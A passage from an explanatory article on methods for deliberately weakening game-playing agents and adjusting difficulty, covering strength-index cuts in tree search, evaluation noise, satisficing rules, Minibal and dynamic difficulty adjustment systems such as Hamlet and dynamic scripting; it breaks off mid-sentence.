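Without the cut, lowering z soon ruins the agent's play. The search gives bad moves a few visits to check them, and an agent that ignores visit counts will play those moves as readily as good ones. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) added the cut for this reason in *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs*. An earlier version of the method, which Sephton, Cowling and Slaven tested on the card game *Lords of War*, chose among a fixed number of the best moves. Like Stockfish's four candidates, that selection can include bad moves, since in some positions only one move is any good. A cut based on visits adapts to the position. If one move saves the queen and the search gives it 950 of 1,000 visits, no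 other move can reach the 95 it needs to remain a candidate, so the agent saves the queen at any z.

Wu and colleagues also proved that the cut puts a floor under the agent's play. Their proof uses the Bradley–Terry model, on which Elo ratings rest. Each player has a strength, and the chance that one player beats another is its share of their combined strength. A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant. The proof treats moves as players and goes as follows:

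1. Assume that within a position, a move's strength is proportional to its visit count raised to some fixed power H.
2. A move with a fraction r of the top move's visits then rates 400 × H × log₁₀ r Elo relative to the top move. This is zero for the top move and negative for the others.
3. The cut removes every move for which r is below a threshold R. Each remaining move therefore rates at least 400 × H × log₁₀ R.
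4. An average of numbers that all lie at or above this floor also lies at or above it, whatever the chances of each. The floor therefore holds for every value of z, and for the average over a whole game.

Without a threshold, r can be close to zero, its logarithm has no lower limit and the floor disappears.

The result depends heavily on the assumption in step 1. To test it, Wu and colleagues estimated H from games at five thresholds and got 4.39 at 0.02, 5.37 at 0.05, about 6.24 at both 0.1 and 0.25, and 3.29 at 0.5. They attributed the differences to moves with very few visits at the low thresholds and to a lack of alternatives at 0.5, where an average of 1.4 moves passed the threshold. The assumption may hold roughly for middling thresholds, but H is clearly not a constant that a developer can look up.

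With H = 6.24 and a threshold of 0.1, the floor is also very low, about 2,500 Elo (400 × 6.24) below the top move. At that gap, the weaker side would almost never score. In practice, the agent stayed far above the floor. Wu and colleagues applied the method to ELF OpenGo, a superhuman Go program, with one second per move and the same threshold. They played 250 games at each setting against the version with z = 0.

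| Strength index z | Elo relative to full strength |
|---|---|
| 2 | −153 |
| 1 | −237 |
| 0 | −644 |
| −1 | −868 |
| −2 | −983 |
| always the least-visited remaining move | −1,088 |

Even the agent that always played the worst remaining move lost only 1,088 Elo, because that move usually had far more than a tenth of the top move's visits. The rating falls by 830 Elo between z = 2 and z = −2, and a straight line fits the results with an error of 47.95 Elo. This roughly linear decline is the method's main attraction for developers, since cutting the number of simulations weakens a Go program only slightly at first and then very suddenly. A program with too few simulations may also misread ladders, which are simple capturing sequences that beginners learn early. However, the line is only a rough guide to individual steps. Going from z = 2 to z = 1 lowers the rating by 84 Elo and going from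 1 to 0 lowers it by 407, though the margins of error on single ratings range from about 50 Elo to over 100.

A range of 800 or even 1,088 Elo doesn't bring a superhuman program down to a beginner's level, because the threshold that prevents absurd moves also prevents play that weak. Wu and colleagues estimated that ELF OpenGo covered ratings from about 3300 to 4300. To reach beginners, they had to add three weaker versions of another Go program, CGI, and apply the softmax rule to each.

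Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, objected that the method changes only the final choice of move and leaves the search identical at every strength. The weakened agent still analyses the game at a superhuman level, then discards some of what it found. They instead steered the search towards moves typical of a given rank, which raised how often the agent's moves in Go matched those of human players from 42.56% to 51.33%. If an agent only has to be weaker, leaving the search unchanged is an advantage, because the developer can adjust z without retraining anything. Quantilisers, a proposal from AI safety research, also combine a cut-off with random choice.

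### Noise in the evaluation

Developers can also make an agent misjudge positions, so that it plays what it takes to be the best move. The simplest version adds a random error to each candidate's final score. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the agent prefers a move that is worse by a gap g to the better one with probability

Φ(−g / (σ√2)).

With σ = 50 points, the agent picks a move that is 40 points worse in 29% of such comparisons and almost never picks one that loses a queen. To make it pick the queen-losing move in 1.7% of comparisons, the developer has to raise σ to 300. The agent then picks the move that is 40 points worse 46% of the time, so it barely distinguishes between ordinary moves.

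When the agent adds noise to the value of every position at the end of the search, as Pawel Koziol's chess engine Rodent can do, it tends to favour positions in which it has many moves and its opponent has few. This happens because the search compares thousands of noisy values and keeps the highest ones on the agent's own turns. Suppose the evaluation is only a random number between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers averages n / (n + 1), which is 0.91 for ten moves and 0.97 for thirty, so having more moves raises the agent's score. By the same reasoning, giving the opponent more moves lowers it. Having more moves than the opponent is a real advantage in chess, so the agent plays somewhat sensibly even with no chess knowledge in its evaluation.

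Engine developers disagree about how well an engine plays with a random evaluation. In *Questions for the Stockfish team*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, Robert Hyatt reported that his engine Crafty still played at about 1800 with a purely random evaluation. He wanted to get it down to 800 or less. Daniel Shawul tried the idea and found that the engine played far below 1000. He pointed out that Crafty's lowest setting was not quite zero, so a little of the real evaluation remained. This could account for much of the difference. When one side is a queen up, even a small fraction of the true score biases every comparison in the right direction, and a search over thousands of positions can pick up that bias. A developer who relies on this kind of noise has to measure the engine's strength in games, because neither the amount of noise nor the quality of the evaluation predicts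 it well.

A designer can also add randomness to the search itself. If the engine searches some randomly chosen moves less deeply than the rest, it will miss what those moves lead to but still judge the others properly. A player may find such errors more believable, since people also miss the consequences of particular moves.

### Random moves and programmed blunders

The crudest method is to play a random legal move every so often and the best move otherwise. If the agent does this on one move in twenty, it makes an average of two random moves in a forty-move game. But in about one such game in eight it makes none (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13), and the human faces the full-strength engine. The agent's rating averages these games with others in which it loses a rook early on. Even a player with a similar rating may find few of the games close.

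An engine can make deliberate mistakes while capping how much each one loses by its own evaluation. Erik Madsen's engine MadChess, for example, accepts a small error on any move and a larger one on a set percentage of moves. Suppose the allowance is usually 20 points but rises to 300 (three pawns) on one move in twenty, and the engine picks at random, with equal probability, among the moves within the allowance. If the candidates score 50, 40, 10 and −50, it normally chooses between the first two. On the other moves it chooses among all four, so it plays the worst with a probability of 1/20 × 1/4, or a little over 1%.

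The table shows four of these methods applied to that position and to one in which only one move saves the queen. In the second position, the other three candidates each score 900 points lower. The random-move agent chooses from 35 legal moves, 34 of which lose the queen.

| Method | Plays the best of 50, 40, 10 and −50 | Loses the queen when one move saves it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's formula at level 0 | 28% | 18% |
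| Noise on the four final scores, σ = 300 | 29% | 4% |
| Random legal move, one turn in twenty | 95% | 5% |
| Error allowance of 20, or 300 one turn in twenty | 49% | 0% |

Stockfish's formula and the noise weaken the agent's ordinary moves about equally, but the agent loses its queen four times as often with the formula. By Romstad's observation, the agent using the formula should therefore be the weaker opponent. The random-move agent loses its queen about as often as the noisy one but otherwise plays perfectly, a pattern players tend to find insulting. The error allowance rules out the worst blunders, so an agent that relies on it may be too strong for a beginner who needs to win a queen now and then.

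None of these rules takes account of how hard a position is for a person. An agent that blunders on a fixed share of turns is as likely to do so on a simple recapture, which hardly any human would miss, as in the middle of a complicated attack. *Ailed* (2026) describes a chess engine whose errors at least depend on the course of the game. After each move, the engine computes a mood score between −100 and +100 from five features of the position and uses it to adjust a neural network's move probabilities. The method needs no search and works with any engine that outputs such probabilities.

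## Can an agent aim for good enough instead of best?

An agent that searches less or picks some bad moves is still trying to win. A developer can also change the objective so that the agent looks for a good enough result. This idea began in economics as a description of how people make decisions.

### Simon's aspiration level

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and look for an option that leads to a satisfactory one. The dividing line is the aspiration level. Someone selling a house might set it at $15,000 and take the first offer that reaches it. Offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller can't compare them all before answering. Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people assign a value to every possible outcome of every option and pick the option with the best prospects.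 Simon objected that there was no evidence of anyone doing these calculations in a complex situation.

Simon also applied the idea to chess. A player needs only a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent does, not the best move. He estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game can go in about 10²⁴ ways, but when he tried his method on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. A player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without looking for other moves that also force mate.

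The aspiration level can change during the search. Simon suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a disappointed searcher eventually settles for something. He introduced the word "satisficing", which combines "satisfy" and "suffice", in a 1956 article about a simple organism that has to find enough food to survive. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, summarise his basic model in three steps:

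1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets it, and take that option.
3. If no option meets it within a fixed period, change the level by a set amount and return to step 2.

A study of the online used-car market reports that nearly all the dealers started with a high price, kept it for a fixed time and then cut it, usually by a predetermined amount, until the car sold.

Simon's decision-makers satisfice, or settle for good enough, because they can't work out what is best. A strong game-playing agent often can, but its developer wants it to accept less. The version of satisficing the agent uses matters a great deal for this purpose.

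### Three rules that choose differently

Some researchers use "satisficing" to mean stopping a search at the first acceptable option. Artinger and colleagues point out that others leave the search out of the definition and treat all options above the aspiration level as equally good. An agent can also try to land as close to the aspiration level as possible.

Suppose an agent examines five moves in alphabetical order and has an aspiration level of 0.50. It gives them these chances of winning:

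| Move | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The three rules lead to different moves, and none of them reliably picks the best one.

| Rule | Move played | Moves examined |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | D | 5 |
| Stop at the first acceptable move | B | 2 |
| Treat all acceptable moves as equal | B, D or E, at random | 5 |
| Get as close as possible to 0.50 | C | 5 |

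If the agent stops at the first acceptable move, its strength depends on the order in which it examines the moves. Chess programs try to examine promising moves first, because this lets them skip more of the search tree. In this position, such a program would start with D, accept it and play at full strength. If the agent shuffles the moves first, B, D and E are equally likely to be the first acceptable move it finds. It then plays like the agent that treats all three as equal, but does less work.

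The agent that treats acceptable moves as equal has an average winning chance of 0.73, well above its aspiration level, and it plays the best move a third of the time. Only the agent with a target always avoids the 0.95 move. However, it plays C, which is below 0.50, because C is closer to the target than E is. The developer can prevent this by having the agent choose the acceptable move with the lowest winning chance, which is E.

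### What satisficing saves

Stopping early is most useful when the agent has to learn the value of its options by trying them. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. A standard solution is the formula that guides Monte Carlo tree search, which gives a bonus to moves the agent has seldom tried.

An agent that wants the best option can never quite stop exploring, since an option that looks poor may only have been unlucky. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, cite a proof that the number of times it must try each inferior option grows at least with the logarithm of the total number of choices. They measured a satisficing agent's loss differently. If M is the aspiration level and m is the option's average payoff, each choice costs the agent

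max(M − m, 0).

A satisficing agent, which aims for good enough, incurs no penalty for choosing any option at or above a set level, even if a better one exists. Under some satisficing objectives, the agent needs to explore only a finite number of times.

*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) describes a rule called policy satisficing. If at least one option's average payoff to date exceeds the aspiration level R, the agent chooses the option with the highest average. Otherwise it chooses at random.

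Suppose there are 100 options with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a single trial reveals an option's payoff. With R = 0.80, a fifth of the options are acceptable, so a satisficing agent finds one after about five tries. It would need about as many if there were 100,000 options. An agent looking for the best option has to try all of them. With 100 options, it gets a payoff of about 0.99, while the satisficing agent averages 0.90 with about 95% fewer trials. Satisficing therefore suits a developer who wants to save effort, but it overshoots on average if the developer wants a payoff of 0.80.

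Random exploration becomes slow when single trials are unreliable. Suppose each trial gives a reward of 1 or 0, and an option that succeeds nine times in ten fails on its first trial. With an aspiration level of R = 0.80, the option's average reward can't exceed that level until it has succeeded five times. An agent that picks at random among 100 options would need over 500 choices on average to get those five successes, if no other option satisfied it first. In Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's simulations with 100 options, the losses from policy satisficing rose rapidly for a similar reason.

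They proposed a better rule, in which the agent chooses the option with the largest value of

n × (E − R),

where n is the number of times it has tried the option and E is the option's average payoff so far. Suppose one option has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another 0.6 over two. With R = 0.7, neither is good enough. They score −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent tries the less familiar one. With R = 0.3, both are good enough and score 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent stays with the familiar one even though its average is lower.

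Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that this agent eventually settles on an acceptable option if there is one. In their simulations, it also found the best option sooner than the standard methods they tested. But they had set R halfway between the payoffs of the best and second-best options, which an agent wouldn't normally know. With R that high, only the best option is acceptable, so a satisficing agent has to find the same option as a maximising one.

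### Slack moves in Go

Many strong Go programs already treat a range of results as equally good, although their designers didn't intend to weaken them. A game of Go ends with a score, but AlphaGo and many of its successors maximise their chance of winning and ignore the margin. If one move has a 99% chance of winning by a single point and another has a 97% chance of winning by twenty, the program plays the first. When several moves are almost certain to win, such programs therefore play slack moves, which give away points without endangering the win.

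*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes this as a limitation of the programs. They often win by small margins, and they play badly in handicap games, where the chance of winning is a poor guide. *SAI* (2019) measured how common slack moves are. The open-source program Leela Zero played 200 games against a weak network and won them all. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 of these games mixed with 20 played by the paper's own program, SAI, which was set to seek high scores. The judges didn't know which program had played each game. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of the SAI games and 11 of the Leela Zero games. The sample is small, but a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013). Leela Zero also won by significantly smaller margins, though it won more often than SAI.

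Maximising the average score instead could lead the agent to give up a certain win for a small chance of a larger one. A move with a 10% chance of winning by 50 points and a 90% chance of losing by one averages 4.1 points, while a certain win by half a point averages only 0.5, so the agent would choose the first move. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) still described score maximisation as an open question, and noted that the two most successful approaches in Go had handled it differently.

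SAI's designers let the program maximise its chance of winning with a variable number of imaginary bonus points. If it is far ahead, it can play as if the opponent had extra points, and then has to keep gaining to stay in front. KataGo's approach, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes, adds a smaller reward for the score. For a final margin of x points, the program receives

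(1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c × f((x − x₀) / b),

where b is the width of the board, x₀ is the margin the program expects when it starts its search, and f is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. With c = 0.5, the score can change the total by at most 1, while the difference between winning and losing is 2. KataGo therefore never prefers a certain loss to a certain win, but it has a reason to collect more points when it is already winning. The curve flattens far from x₀, so an unlikely huge gain counts for little.

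A half-point loss to Leela Zero doesn't show that the game was close, because the program gives up only points that don't affect whether it wins, and it might have played better moves against a stronger player. To give a human a real chance, a developer has to make the agent accept a lower probability of winning, not just a smaller margin.

### Minibal's two objectives

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Minibal*, did this by making a close result the agent's objective. They started from Unbounded Minimax, a form of minimax without a fixed depth that keeps extending the line of play that currently looks best. It gives positive values to positions that favour the agent and negative values to those that favour the opponent. Zero stands for a draw. Minibal still assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the agent, but it uses one of two rules for the agent's own moves:

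- **Nearest to zero:** The agent chooses the move whose value is closest to zero, whether positive or negative.
- **Smallest positive:** The agent chooses the lowest value that isn't negative. If all the values are negative, it chooses the one closest to zero.

If four moves have values of 0.60, 0.05, −0.02 and −0.40, the full-strength agent plays the 0.60 move, the smallest-positive agent plays the 0.05 move and the nearest-to-zero agent plays the −0.02 move. The two Minibal rules can differ only when some moves leave the agent slightly behind and others leave it level or ahead.

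Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested both rules in chess, xiangqi (Chinese chess), international draughts, Lines of Action, Connect6, Outer-Open-Gomoku and Havannah. For each game, they trained 40 neural networks to evaluate positions and ranked them in a tournament. The agent used the 20 strongest networks and its opponent used the 20 weakest, which the researchers weakened further by using versions from day 20 of the 70-day training. The opponent always played to win and had one second per move, while the agent had between 0.01 and 20 seconds. Every strong network played every weak one twice, once with each side moving first. For each time limit, this gave 800 matches per game, or 5,600 in total.

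The table gives the results at 20 seconds per move. The average result counts a win as 100, a draw as 0 and a loss as −100. The final score, from −1 to 1, measures how one-sided the end of the game was, using the remaining pieces in some games and the game's length in others.

| Agent's objective | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average result | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win (full strength) | 95% | 3% | 2% | 92.7 | 0.59 |
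| Smallest positive | 21% | 54% | 24% | −3.0 | −0.02 |
| Nearest to zero | 1% | 30% | 69% | −69.0 | −0.21 |

The smallest-positive agent came close to an even result without any information about its opponent's skill. But more than half of its games were draws, so a human who wants to win might find playing it less satisfying than you would expect from the average.

The nearest-to-zero agent lost most of its games, usually by a narrow margin. Its objective treats a narrow loss as no worse than an equally narrow win. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suspect that it enters slightly losing positions too often, which gives even a weak opponent many chances to win. They haven't tested this explanation. In two of the seven games, the agent did about as well as the smallest-positive one.

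The smallest-positive agent can also lose games it could have won, because it prefers a move that seems to leave it barely ahead to one that certainly wins. A chess player who saw it pass up an obvious checkmate would probably feel patronised. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tried making the agent take any win it had fully worked out, which raised its average result from −3.0 to 9.8. They suggest applying this only to wins within a set number of moves, since a human is unlikely to notice a missed win that was long and difficult.

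All the opponents in these tests were programs. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave argue that closer games are more engaging for people and better for learning, but they didn't have the means to run a proper study with human players. Unlike programs, people might get bored with draws or suspect that their opponent is holding back, so the results don't show whether people would enjoy playing Minibal.

### Modest aims, hard searching

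Minibal doesn't save computation. It uses the same strong networks as the full-strength agent and can search just as long, because it has to predict how the game will go to keep it close. Steering a game to a particular result can be harder than winning by any margin. Policy satisficing saves effort because the agent stops once it finds something acceptable, whereas Minibal keeps looking for the move that best fits its target. This distinction also matters for aspiration-based designs in AI safety, where some researchers argue that even a satisficing agent may have reason to become a maximiser.

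In a further experiment, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave replaced the opponent with a much weaker one, a basic Monte Carlo tree search program with no evaluation function. The full-strength agent won 99.64% of its games with only a hundredth of a second per move, so limiting its computing would hardly have helped the opponent. The smallest-positive agent was almost evenly matched with the opponent at one second per move, winning 27% of its games, drawing 48% and losing 25%. Extra searching, at 20 seconds per move, raised its average result to 38.

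Cohen-Solal and Cazenave attribute the imbalance to there being too many possible positions for the agent to find a perfectly balanced strategy in a reasonable time. But if that were the whole explanation, more time should have brought the result closer to zero. A more likely reason is that the agent aims to finish slightly ahead and gets better at this when it can search longer. As Cohen-Solal and Cazenave note, the networks may also misjudge the positions, because they learned from games between strong players and a very weak opponent produces unfamiliar positions.

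The recommended approach is to adjust the search time until the results are even. This works, but it gives up part of Minibal's main advantage, because the developer now needs to know roughly how weak the opponent is.

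## How does an agent adjust its strength to its opponent?

A fixed difficulty level suits only players whose skill matches it. Spronck, Ponsen and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting*, list three problems with the usual difficulty settings: there are only three or four levels, players have to choose one before they can tell which fits, and a higher level usually makes enemies tougher without changing their tactics. With dynamic difficulty adjustment, the game changes its difficulty in response to how the player is doing.

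Most systems work as a loop:

1. Estimate how the player is doing from results, health or the position on the board.
2. Compare the estimate with a target, such as winning half the games.
3. Change a setting to bring the two closer, and return to step 1.

A developer could build such a loop around the strength index z, which sets how strongly a tree-search agent favours its most-visited moves. For example, a Go program could lower z by 0.25 after each win and raise it by 0.25 after each loss. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one point of z was worth about 200 Elo on average, so each game would change the program's strength by about 50 Elo. The program would need at least ten games to match a player 500 Elo below its starting strength.

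If the program changes z by a whole point after each game, it needs only three games to adjust, but one lucky win for the player makes the next game 200 Elo harder. By the Elo formula, ignoring draws, chance results would typically leave the program about 95 Elo from the player's level with the small steps and about 210 with the large ones. A designer can start with large steps and shrink them. The program can also lower z during a game as its chance of winning rises. This adjusts its strength sooner, but a few moves are weak evidence of a player's skill.

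### Hamlet

The setting in step 3 can be outside the agent. Hunicke and Chapman's *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* describes Hamlet, an early system for the engine of the shooter *Half-Life*. Hamlet mainly adjusts the player's supplies. It looks for players who are "flailing", meaning they repeatedly run out of what they need to get through a fight.

Hamlet records how much damage the player takes per unit of time, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the hits are independent and the fight doesn't change in character, total damage over a time t roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μt and standard deviation σ√t. A player with health h then dies within that time with probability

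1 − Φ((h − μt) / (σ√t)).

Suppose the player has 45 points of health and loses 3 per second on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance of dying is 17% within ten seconds and 50% within fifteen. A health pack worth 25 points would cut the fifteen-second chance to 10%. Hits in a real fight tend to come in bursts, so the formula probably understates the danger to a player who seems safe.

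When the risk is too high, Hamlet can place a health pack nearby, strengthen the player's ammunition or put more supplies on the bodies of defeated enemies. Hunicke and Chapman also planned to weaken the enemies. Changes to an enemy that is already fighting take effect at once, but the player may notice them. They are easier to hide if made before the enemy appears, but then their effect is harder to predict. If the system guesses wrong, it may have to correct the mistake mid-fight, and Hunicke and Chapman warned that repeated corrections could make the game erratic. They therefore wanted to give each intervention a penalty based on how often the player had died at that spot and how often the game had already helped.

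The target doesn't have to be an even contest. Hamlet's "Comfort Zone" policy was meant to keep players at about half health, and its "Discomfort Zone" policy to keep experienced players at 15 or 20% most of the time. Hunicke and Chapman had not yet tested either policy on players, but planned to do so with heart-rate monitors.

The best-known visible adjustment is the "rubber band" effect in racing games. *Dynamic game difficulty balancing* describes how computer-driven cars become much faster when they fall behind. A player who notices that no lead lasts has little reason to drive well before the final lap. Games with supplies can avoid such obvious effects by changing those supplies instead.

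### Dynamic scripting

Spronck and colleagues changed the agents' tactics instead. Many role-playing games control each enemy with a script, a list of rules such as "if my health is below 50%, try to heal". In dynamic scripting, developers write more rules than any one script needs and give each a weight. Before every fight, the game builds a new script by drawing rules at random, with probability proportional to their weights. In the main tests, a fighter drew five rules from twenty and a wizard ten from fifty.

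After the fight, each agent gets a fitness F between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its team won, whether it survived, its team's health and the damage to the enemy. The rules it used then change in weight by

- −P × (b − F) / b, if F is below b
- R × (F − b) / (1 − b), if F is b or more

where b is the break-even fitness, and P and R are the largest penalty and reward. Spronck and colleagues set b at 0.3 because the most successful losers scored about 0.2 and the least successful winners about 0.4. In the difficulty tests below, P and R were both 100.

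Suppose a fighter's twenty rules all start with a weight of 100. The fighter uses three of them and wins with a fitness of 0.8. Each of the three gains 71, and the other seventeen lose about 12.5 each to keep the total at 2,000. Each used rule's chance of being drawn first rises from 5% to almost 9%.

Game publishers feared that enemies able to learn during a game would learn to play badly. Dynamic scripting reduces this risk because developers wrote every rule, so even an unlucky selection of rules usually gives a sensible script. It also learns fairly quickly. Against seven fixed tactics, the learning team took between 13 and 53 fights on average to pull consistently ahead. When the researchers gave higher starting weights to rules that were known to work, this fell to between 10 and 17, where 10 was the lowest value their measure allowed.

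### Three ways to hold the agent back

Dynamic scripting on its own learns to win as often as it can. Spronck and colleagues tried three changes to make it win about half its fights.

High-fitness penalising gives the largest reward for a mediocre result. It replaces F in the weight formula with

- F / p, if F is p or less
- (1 − F) / p, if F is more than p

where p is the fitness that earns the full reward. It starts at 0.7, rises by 0.01 when the computer loses and falls by 0.01 when it wins, within limits of 0.65 and 0.75. With p at 0.7, a rule gains 100 points for a fitness of 0.7 but loses 52 for a fitness of 0.9.

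Weight clipping sets a maximum weight and reduces any weight above it to that maximum. The maximum starts at 2,000, falls by 10% after each win for the computer and rises by 10% after each loss, but never drops below the starting weight of 100. As the maximum falls, the weights become more equal and the choice of rules more random.

Top culling uses the same moving cap but doesn't change the weights. Instead, the game can't select a rule while its weight is above the cap. If three rules have weights of 600, 150 and 50 and the cap is 400, clipping cuts the first rule's weight to 400, which still leaves it the most likely choice. Culling keeps the weight at 600 but makes the rule unavailable.

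In a simulated role-playing game, a learning team of two fighters and two wizards played 150 fights against an identical team that used one of eight fixed tactics. Spronck and colleagues counted the learning team's wins in the last 100 fights and averaged them over 100 repetitions. They considered the teams evenly matched if the average was between 45 and 55.

| Opponents' tactic | No limit | High-fitness penalising | Weight clipping | Top culling |
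|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 61.2 | 46.0 | 50.6 | 46.3 |
| Disabling spells | 86.3 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 52.2 |
| Curses | 56.2 | 42.8 | 48.4 | 46.4 |
| Defensive | 66.1 | 39.7 | 52.7 | 49.2 |
| Novice | 75.1 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| Random, one tactic per team | 55.8 | 37.7 | 50.0 | 47.4 |
| Random, one tactic per agent | 58.8 | 44.0 | 51.8 | 48.8 |
| New tactic after each loss | 51.1 | 34.4 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

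Top culling produced an even game against all eight tactics, weight clipping against seven and high-fitness penalising against two. Top culling was also the most consistent. Against the novice tactic, its number of wins had a standard deviation of 3.4, compared with 5.4 for weight clipping and 13.3 for high-fitness penalising.

### Why removing the best rules worked

Clipping failed only against the disabling tactic, which is so weak that a team choosing its rules with equal weights won 67 of 100 fights. Clipping can at most make the weights equal, so it can't make the agent weaker than that team. Culling can make the agent weaker because it leaves only the less successful rules to choose from.

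High-fitness penalising usually failed because the agent lost too often, and the formula may be why. Dividing by p lowers the break-even fitness from 0.3 to 0.21, so a rule loses only 4 points instead of 33 after a narrow defeat with a fitness of 0.2. The reward drops from 100 to about 18 as soon as fitness passes 0.7, and becomes a penalty above 0.79. The agent therefore learns to avoid convincing wins far more than close defeats. Spronck and colleagues thought a different fitness function might have given better results.

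Culling also lets the agent keep learning how to win. If the player improves and the computer starts to lose, the cap rises and the strong rules become available again. An agent trained towards mediocre results would have to learn those rules again.

The computer's win rate depends on how much the cap changes after each win or loss. A 10% cut followed by a 10% rise leaves the cap 1% lower, so the cap holds steady when the computer wins about 47.5% of its fights. Culling's average win rate over the eight tactics was 48.1%. When Spronck and colleagues cut the cap by 30% after each win, the computer won 35 fights in 100 against the novice tactic. With a 30% cut and a 10% rise, the cap would hold steady at a 21% win rate, but it can't go below 100, which probably kept the agent from becoming weak enough to lose that often.

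The researchers repeated the test in the commercial game *Neverwinter Nights*, against the game's own scripts. Top culling cut the learning team's wins from 79.4 to 49.8 in 100, and the standard deviation over ten tests fell from 12.7 to 3.4. No humans took part in either experiment. In the simulation, the agents had 50 fights to learn before the count began. A player may not meet the same kind of enemy that many times in a whole game, so a studio would need good starting weights.

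### Choosing lower-ranked actions

Andrade, Ramalho and colleagues, in *Challenge-Sensitive Action Selection* (2005), also separated learning to win from holding back. Their agent played *Knock'Em*, a fighting game with thirteen actions, and learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. For each action a in each situation s, the agent stores a value Q(s, a), its estimate of all future reward, with later rewards counting for less. After acting, it updates the value by

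Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × V − Q(s, a)),

where r is the immediate reward, V is the highest Q-value in the new situation, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on the future. In *Knock'Em*, r was the damage the agent dealt minus the damage it took. With the values the researchers used, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, suppose an action has a Q-value of 10, earns a reward of 6 and leads to a situation worth 20. Its new value is 10 + 0.5 × (6 + 18 − 10) = 17.

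A full-strength agent plays the action with the highest value. The adaptive agent starts each contest with the sixth highest and reviews its choice every 100 game cycles, or about ten times per fight. If it has less health than the player, the game is too easy and it moves up one rank, to the fifth-best action. If it is at least 10 points ahead, it moves down one. Otherwise it stays where it is. (One sentence in the paper reverses these directions, but this contradicts the rule the researchers set out earlier.)

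Andrade and colleagues considered rewarding the agent directly for keeping the fight even, but rejected this because the agent would have to learn each player's level before it could challenge an expert. It might also learn to hit the player hard and then stand still until the player caught up. Choosing actions at random has a similar problem, because an agent that jumps backwards when nothing threatens it looks broken.

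The agent fought each of three programs 30 times. The figures are its average lead in health at the end of a fight, out of 100 points.

| Opponent | Full-strength agent | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written script | 52.5 | 0.4 |
| Random actions | 55.5 | 4.5 |
| Full-strength learning agent | −2.2 | −7.3 |

None of the adaptive agent's averages differed significantly from zero, but individual fights had a standard deviation of between 20 and 24 points, so one side often finished well ahead.

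Many actions are rewarded only after a delay, so if the review cycle is too short, the agent changes rank and abandons its plans before the reward arrives, which makes its behaviour look random. If the cycle is too long, the agent can't keep up with a player who is improving. Ranks are also a crude measure of how good an action is, because the sixth-best action may be nearly as good as the best in one situation and a serious mistake in another.

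### Aiming for level health

Tree search gives the agent a forecast of the result of each action, so it can choose by size instead of rank. Demediuk, Tamassia and colleagues, in *Measuring Player Skill Using Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, used an agent called ROSAS (reactive outcome-sensitive action selection) in the fighting game *FightingICE*. It searches as if it wanted to win, and scores each action by the lead in health it expects to have afterwards. It then plays the action that maximises

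−|score|,

which is the one with a score closest to zero. If four actions would leave the agent 35, 12 and 3 points ahead and 15 behind, it chooses the lead of 3. Minibal's nearest-to-zero rule is similar, but it applies to the agent's own moves throughout the search, while ROSAS changes only the final choice.

ROSAS finished an average of 1 point behind other programs and 9 points behind humans. The standard deviation was 17 points against programs and 34 against humans, so individual fights against humans were much less even.

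An agent that aims for equal health has no reason to attack when health is already equal. *Monte Carlo tree search based algorithms for dynamic difficulty adjustment* (2017) therefore also tested "proactive" agents that go on fighting. These agents are more believable, but their final health difference is less close to zero. The paper's "true" variants build the target into the search by giving higher values to simulated fights that end with nearly equal health.

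In *Challenging AI* (2019), people played against three adjusting agents based on tree search. Vang's *The Impact of Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment on Player Experience in Video Games* (2021) puts the number of participants at 31. An agent with the target built into its search won 51% of its fights, ROSAS won 46% and a version of Andrade and colleagues' method won 41%, so all three came fairly close to an even score. People may not want an even score, however. These players enjoyed ROSAS most, although the first agent came closer to even, and Cutting, Deterding and colleagues found that matching difficulty to skill did not affect engagement or enjoyment (*Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*).

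The actions an agent chooses to stay level with an opponent can also be used to estimate the opponent's skill. Demediuk and colleagues averaged the forecast change in health over all the actions ROSAS chose. To stay level, ROSAS has to keep choosing actions that gain health against a strong opponent and actions that lose health against a weak one. The averages for four programs were 0.42, 0.24, −0.86 and −1.67, which ranked them in the same order as TrueSkill, a system that rates players from their games against each other. Two random orderings of four programs would agree one time in 24, so this is only modest evidence. The researchers also ranked five humans after one game each, but had no TrueSkill ratings to compare with that ranking.

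### AlphaDDA

Board games have no health bar, so the agent has to judge who is winning from the position. *AlphaDDA* uses a trained AlphaZero-style network that gives each position a value from −1 (the agent is losing) to 1 (it is winning). The program averages the latest few values and uses this average, v, in one of three ways.

AlphaDDA1 changes the number of simulations in the search to

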